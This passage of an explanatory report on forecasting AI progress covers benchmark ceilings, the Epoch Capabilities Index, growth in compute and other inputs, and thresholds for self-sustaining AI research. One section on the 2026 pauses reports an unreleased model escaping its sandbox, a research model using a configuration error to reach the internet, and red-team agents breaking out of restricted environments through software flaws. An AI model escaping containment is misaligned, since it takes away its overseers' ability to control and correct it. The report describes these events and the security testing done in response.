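The horizon doubles between months 8 and 12 and again between months 20 and 24, but the score on one-hour tasks rises by 17 points in the first period and only 5 in the second. The score on four-hour tasks rises by 13 points in the second period. Someone who saw only the one-hour scores might wrongly conclude that progress was ending.

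A benchmark's true ceiling can be slightly below 100% if its answer key contains errors, and a forecaster can try to estimate that ceiling by fitting an S-curve. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, April 2026) fitted S-curves to five benchmarks, using the best score so far at each date. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, a logistic curve fitted far better than a straight line and gave a ceiling of 92%, but in September OpenAI reported a score of 96%.

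Near the top of the scale it is better to count wrong answers, and by that measure the four-point error is large. The fitted ceiling implied that no model would ever get fewer than 8% of the questions wrong, and five months later OpenAI reported half that rate. The curve had four constants and was fitted to only eight data points. Krakauer's fits to other benchmarks have the same weakness, but they err by going too high. For HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the best curve had an impossible ceiling of 104%. For two sets of mathematics problems, the best fit was a straight line, which would also eventually pass 100%.

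Krakauer was describing how benchmarks saturate, not forecasting scores, so this isn't a failed prediction in the usual sense. But it is an out-of-sample test of a fitted ceiling, and the result is the same as for the time horizons. The ceiling was too low, as ceilings from early S-curve fits tend to be, even though this benchmark was nearly saturated.

### An index without a fixed ceiling

One way to avoid the limit of 100% is to combine easy and hard benchmarks on a single scale. Epoch AI does this in its Epoch Capabilities Index, using a method from educational testing that Anson Ho and colleagues described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Each AI model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness s. The expected score is

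score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

A program finds the values of C, D and s that best fit all the published scores. For example, two benchmarks might both have a steepness of 1, with difficulties of 0 and 6. Three models with capabilities of 3, 5 and 7 would score 95%, 99.3% and 99.9% on the easy benchmark, where progress would seem to have stopped, and 5%, 27% and 73% on the hard one. The index would show the same gain in capability from the first model to the second as from the second to the third.

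The method works as long as researchers keep adding harder benchmarks and test some of the same models on both old and new ones. C has no upper limit, so the index can rise indefinitely, but it can also level off if models stop improving. The drawback, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, is that the index's units have no direct meaning, whereas a time horizon is measured in hours.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives GPT-4 a score of 125.8 in March 2023 and OpenAI's o1 a score of 142.3 in December 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Epoch's page on GPT-6 Astra lists a score of 167 in September 2026. According to Epoch, the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, almost twice as fast as before. A straight line from GPT-4 at the earlier rate of about 8 points a year would have reached only about 153 by September 2026, so simple extrapolation from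 the longer record again predicted too little progress.

The index also provides a check on the S-curve of February 2026. Naam reports that about five points on the index have corresponded to one doubling of METR's 80% time horizon. At 15 points a year, the horizon would double every four months, which matches recent estimates of METR's trend. If horizons had been approaching a ceiling of 200 minutes, GPT-5's successors could have gained only about half a doubling, or roughly three points. Instead, the best score rose by 17 points in thirteen months. The check isn't fully independent, because the conversion comes from models that METR had tested, but it doesn't depend on the few very long tasks that made the 2026 horizons uncertain.

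Epoch's index has risen steadily since 2024, with no clear further acceleration. By contrast, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's index of its own models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR examined the company's internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), but outsiders can't fully check the figure because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The two indices can both be right. Naam argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the leading models, which would raise the company's growth rate without raising that of the frontier.

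## What AI's inputs say about slowdown and acceleration

Curves fitted to AI capability leave out the causes of its growth. A forecaster can include them by predicting the inputs to AI development (computing power, money, electricity, chips, data and better algorithms) and then estimating how capability will respond. Some inputs are fairly predictable a year or two ahead, because companies order chips and start building data centres well before they use them. The response of capability is much less certain.

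### Growth rates and limits

Epoch AI estimates that training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, has grown about fivefold a year for leading language models since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. The computing capacity of newly sold AI chips has grown more slowly since 2024, at about 2.5-fold a year, after roughly sixfold growth in 2023. Epoch AI sees some evidence of further slowing in chip sales, but the slowdown isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

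Leading developers can increase their compute faster than the world's supply grows for a while by taking a larger share of it. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI had 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute had been quadrupling each year, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. If the two companies start with a combined 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's stock triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% in five. By about 2030, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's stock. They would reach that limit sooner if Google, Meta and others also want a larger share.

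Continued quadrupling after that would require total spending on AI chips and data centres to more than double every year. That spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, which Epoch AI thinks would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

Borrowing can postpone the financial limit. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that five large technology companies' capital spending was on course to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. But Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes that money is unlikely to be the immediate constraint. Lenders have supplied nearly $50 billion for data centres and chips that Anthropic announced when its annual revenue was below $9 billion. Most of this debt depends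 on promises by Broadcom and Google, which profit from the chips, to cover part of the losses if payments stop. A loss of confidence could therefore hurt the borrowers and their guarantors at the same time.

Electricity may run short by about 2030. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* cites an Epoch AI projection that the leading AI supercomputer in June 2030 would need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts. The largest known site now has about 1.1 gigawatts. In an earlier study, summarised by The Decoder, Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 a local power supply could support a training run of 1 to 5 gigawatts, and a network of distant sites could support one of 2 to 45 gigawatts. A 9-gigawatt system is above the local range but well within the range for distant sites, so the limit depends on whether developers can spread one training run across many sites.

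Chip makers are short of fast memory and of advanced packaging, which joins the parts of a chip together. Calculations per second can be a misleading measure of how much AI the chips can run. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given capability. If it triples, developers can train an equally good model with a third of the compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates of its growth for leading models, ranging from 2.5-fold to tenfold a year. The estimates differ partly because some cover only the first stage of training. Since nobody observes algorithmic efficiency directly, researchers usually calculate it as the improvement that growing compute doesn't explain.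 Any error in the compute figures, which have been uncertain since 2024, therefore affects the efficiency estimates too.

| Input | Recent growth | When it may bind |
|---|---|---|
| Compute at leading developers | about fourfold a year | about 2028 to 2030, as their share of the world's chips runs out of room |
| Capital spending by large cloud companies | about 70% a year | after 2027, unless the economy speeds up |
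| Electricity for OpenAI's data centres | threefold a year | about 2030 |
| New chip capacity | 2.5-fold a year | no firm date |
| Data | no reliable series | no agreed date |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 2.5-fold to tenfold a year | no date |

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* concludes that exponential growth in compute, investment, data, hardware and energy will probably continue until 2030. It lists tight regulation, a change in investor sentiment, and shortages of chips or power among the things that could interrupt this growth. Progress would continue even if growth in these inputs hit a limit, because flat spending still adds chips every year and newer chips give better value.

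### What slower compute growth would do

Suppose that the logarithm of the time horizon h rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute C:

ln h = a + c · ln C

The horizon's growth rate is then c times the growth rate of compute. If compute grows by a factor G each year, the doubling time of the horizon is proportional to 1/ln G. With a doubling time of four months at fivefold growth, a drop to twofold growth gives

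4 × ln 5 / ln 2 = 4 × 1.609 / 0.693 = 9.3 months

The last column of the table starts from the 16-hour horizon METR reported for Claude Mythos Preview and ends at a working month of 167 hours.

| Growth of compute per year | Doubling time of the horizon | Time from 16 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 4.0 months | 14 months |
| 4-fold | 4.6 months | 16 months |
| 3-fold | 5.9 months | 20 months |
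| 2-fold | 9.3 months | 31 months |
| 1.3-fold | 25 months | 83 months |

The bottom row is what a developer would get from flat spending, since AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year.

This calculation attributes all progress to compute, including progress in algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency instead triples every year regardless of compute, the product of compute and algorithmic efficiency grows 15-fold a year before the slowdown and sixfold after it. The doubling time then rises only to 4 × ln 15 / ln 6, or about six months. The choice between the nine-month and six-month estimates depends on whether researchers need ever more compute to find better algorithms.

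Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that experiments, which need compute, are the only input to algorithmic research. Compute therefore raises the time horizon both directly and through better algorithms. They checked the direct effect on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which the algorithms stay the same while compute varies. The logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, although it flattened a little at the high end.

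One projection is based on OpenAI's own spending forecast, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. In this projection, an AI model with a one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability it arrives seven years later than on the old trend. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the remaining growth has to happen after the slowdown begins.

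Their evidence for proportionality is weaker than it looks, because any two quantities that grow exponentially over the same years are proportional in logarithms. Staff numbers at leading developers, for example, also grew steadily, two- to threefold a year. Later data are also hard to reconcile with the model. OpenAI's research compute and time horizon had grown at nearly the same rate, so a horizon that doubles every four months, or grows eightfold a year, would require research compute to grow about eightfold too. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total compute grew about fourfold in each of 2024 and 2025. Either developers moved a much larger share of their compute into research and training, or something other than compute sped up progress.

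The dates have moved as a result. If the time horizon doubles every four months from 16 hours in the spring of 2026, it will reach one month in mid-2027, before the projected slowdown starts. Slower compute growth would therefore delay only later milestones.

An appendix to Cunningham and colleagues' paper contains a much harsher possibility, in which better algorithms help only if developers also have enough compute to exploit them. Let A be algorithmic efficiency and T training compute. In place of the usual A · T, capability is

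min(A, T) · T

If T stops growing, capability stops at T², however good the algorithms become. This assumption is deliberately extreme, but it fits a finding that algorithmic progress has been faster for large training runs than for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues also give a less worrying explanation, that researchers looked for algorithms suited to large runs because they expected to have more compute. If compute stopped growing, they might look for different algorithms.

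### When AI research speeds itself up

Whitfill and colleagues' model rules out the opposite case, in which AI does enough research to accelerate its own improvement. Let R be research effort, which combines people, experiments and the work of AI models. A simple version of the equation that Cunningham and colleagues start from, with the same form as Kremer's equation for technology, is

dA/dt = R^λ · A^(1−β)

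Here λ measures how much more effort helps, and β how quickly further improvements become harder to find. Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, R^λ / A^β. For this rate to stay constant, effort has to grow fast enough to offset the rising difficulty, so

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of R

The ratio λ/β is the return to research. If it is 1, tripling research effort eventually triples algorithmic efficiency.

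Now suppose that better algorithms produce better AI models, which add to research effort, so that R rises in proportion to A^m even if the number of people and chips is fixed. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(mλ−β), which increases as A increases if

m · λ/β > 1

Above this threshold of 1, progress accelerates even without more people or chips. If the constants never changed, progress would be hyperbolic and would reach infinity in a finite time. At exactly 1 it is exponential, and below 1 it gradually slows unless developers keep adding people and chips.

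Cunningham and colleagues use rough estimates to quantify the condition. They estimate the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both been growing about threefold a year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where multiplying compute by 2.72 has added about 6.5 points, and assume that better algorithms have the same effect. Each additional point must then raise research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15%, for progress to keep accelerating on its own. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive to meet the condition.

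Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual productivity gain is 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not established that AI made engineers faster. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain, and dividing ln 4 by 16 gives about 0.09 per point. The fourfold figure comes from a survey about a different model, Mythos Preview, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high.

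Small changes in the assumptions can reverse the result:

- If algorithmic efficiency is growing tenfold a year and research effort threefold, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7% a point, which is less than 9%.
- If labour makes up a third of research costs, a fourfold gain in labour raises total research effort only 1.6-fold, or 3% a point.
- If the whole fourfold gain came with the last 8 of the 16 points, the recent rate is 17% a point, above the original threshold.

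So the estimate can't rule out that a self-sustaining acceleration has already begun. But the low figure for labour's share is probably closer to the truth than the fourfold gain taken at face value. In METR's survey, technical workers reported gains of only 1.4-fold to twofold.

The feedback matters even below the threshold. At 9% a point, a 1% improvement in algorithms adds about 0.6% to research effort. With a return of 1, that eventually adds another 0.6% to algorithmic efficiency, then 0.3%, and so on, for a total of about 2.4% including the original 1%. Growth in people and chips would therefore have more than twice the effect it would have without the feedback, and a slowdown in them would reduce progress by correspondingly more.

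### What the developers' figures measure

Developers have published figures on their own use of AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic report in which the amount of code each engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Mythos Preview made better decisions about AI research than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. An OpenAI chart reproduced by the programmer Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August.

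Most of these figures measure AI use rather than discoveries. A company that spends $600 a day on a researcher's AI use presumably finds it valuable, but people also write code they would otherwise have skipped when AI makes it easy. The figure for research decisions is closer to what a forecaster needs, although it comes from the company that sells the model.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that help with an apple harvest but so far pick only the low-hanging fruit. Their early gains can be large and still run out soon. METR tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had already made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR estimated that each further 1% took them about 16 hours, or $2,500, though it calls this estimate very uncertain. At that rate,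 $10,000 of human work would yield about 4%. According to The Decoder, six AI models could each spend up to $10,000 from an already highly optimised starting point, and made only small contributions. That starting point makes the speedrun a fairer test of research than tasks where easy gains remain.

Bottlenecks can limit AI research just as they limit the economy. If training has two steps that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them, overall efficiency can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow skills, such as optimising code against a clear score, from the broader ones that most jobs need. The narrow skills could improve each other rapidly while the effect on the economy stayed modest.

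Better models also earn more revenue, which pays for more compute, but this feedback loop is slower. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. It suggests that coding agents may have caused a temporary spurt, as ChatGPT did in 2023, and that growth may consist of stacked S-curves. If revenue kept tripling every year, it would equal the present world economy in about six years, so either its growth slows before then or AI transforms the economy.

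### The pauses of 2026

Developers and governments can also slow AI deliberately. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed test environment. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in some of the training for models it planned to release, and a longer hold, lifted on 28 August, on its largest planned run.

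In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws, which the company then fixed. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported further weaknesses on 22 October and had not verified OpenAI's repairs.

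The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. If they had stopped all progress at OpenAI, a horizon that doubles every four months would be 13% lower, a difference far smaller than METR's measurement error. The true effect was probably smaller still, because other research and chip deliveries could continue. The pauses show that a developer will stop for safety reasons, but they had almost no effect on the trend. A year-long halt across the industry would delay progress by about three doublings, but the data on inputs give no evidence about how likely such a halt is.

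Local opposition to data centres works more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that it led developers to cancel at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026, and projects worth $85 billion over three years. The $85 billion is small next to yearly spending of nearly $1 trillion, but restrictions on building could last much longer than a voluntary pause.

### How much the inputs narrow the range

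Extrapolation alone leaves a wide range of forecasts. Over four years, METR's doubling times of three to seven months give between 7 and 16 doublings, so the longest projected time horizon is more than 500 times the shortest.

Data on inputs don't remove this uncertainty, because forecasters still need the past trend to convert compute into capability. Applying the proportional model to all of METR's doubling times, with compute growth of twofold to fivefold, gives 3 to 16 doublings over four years. This range is wider than the simple trend's, mainly because it allows for a slowdown in compute growth. A self-sustaining acceleration would also raise the upper end.

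For forecasts of the next year or two, inputs are more useful than S-curves fitted to past scores. Chip orders, loans and buildings under construction make a collapse in compute growth before 2028 fairly unlikely. That is a better reason to expect continued progress than the fact that the curve hasn't bent yet. A fitted S-curve can put its midpoint, after which growth slows, in a year when developers are still rapidly adding compute.

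Inputs also provide an early test of the rival explanations. If compute growth at the leading developers falls to 2.5-fold a year, the proportional model predicts that a four-month doubling time will lengthen to seven months. If the doubling time stays at four months, either better algorithms depend less on compute than Whitfill and colleagues assume, or research done by AI is compensating for the slower growth in compute.
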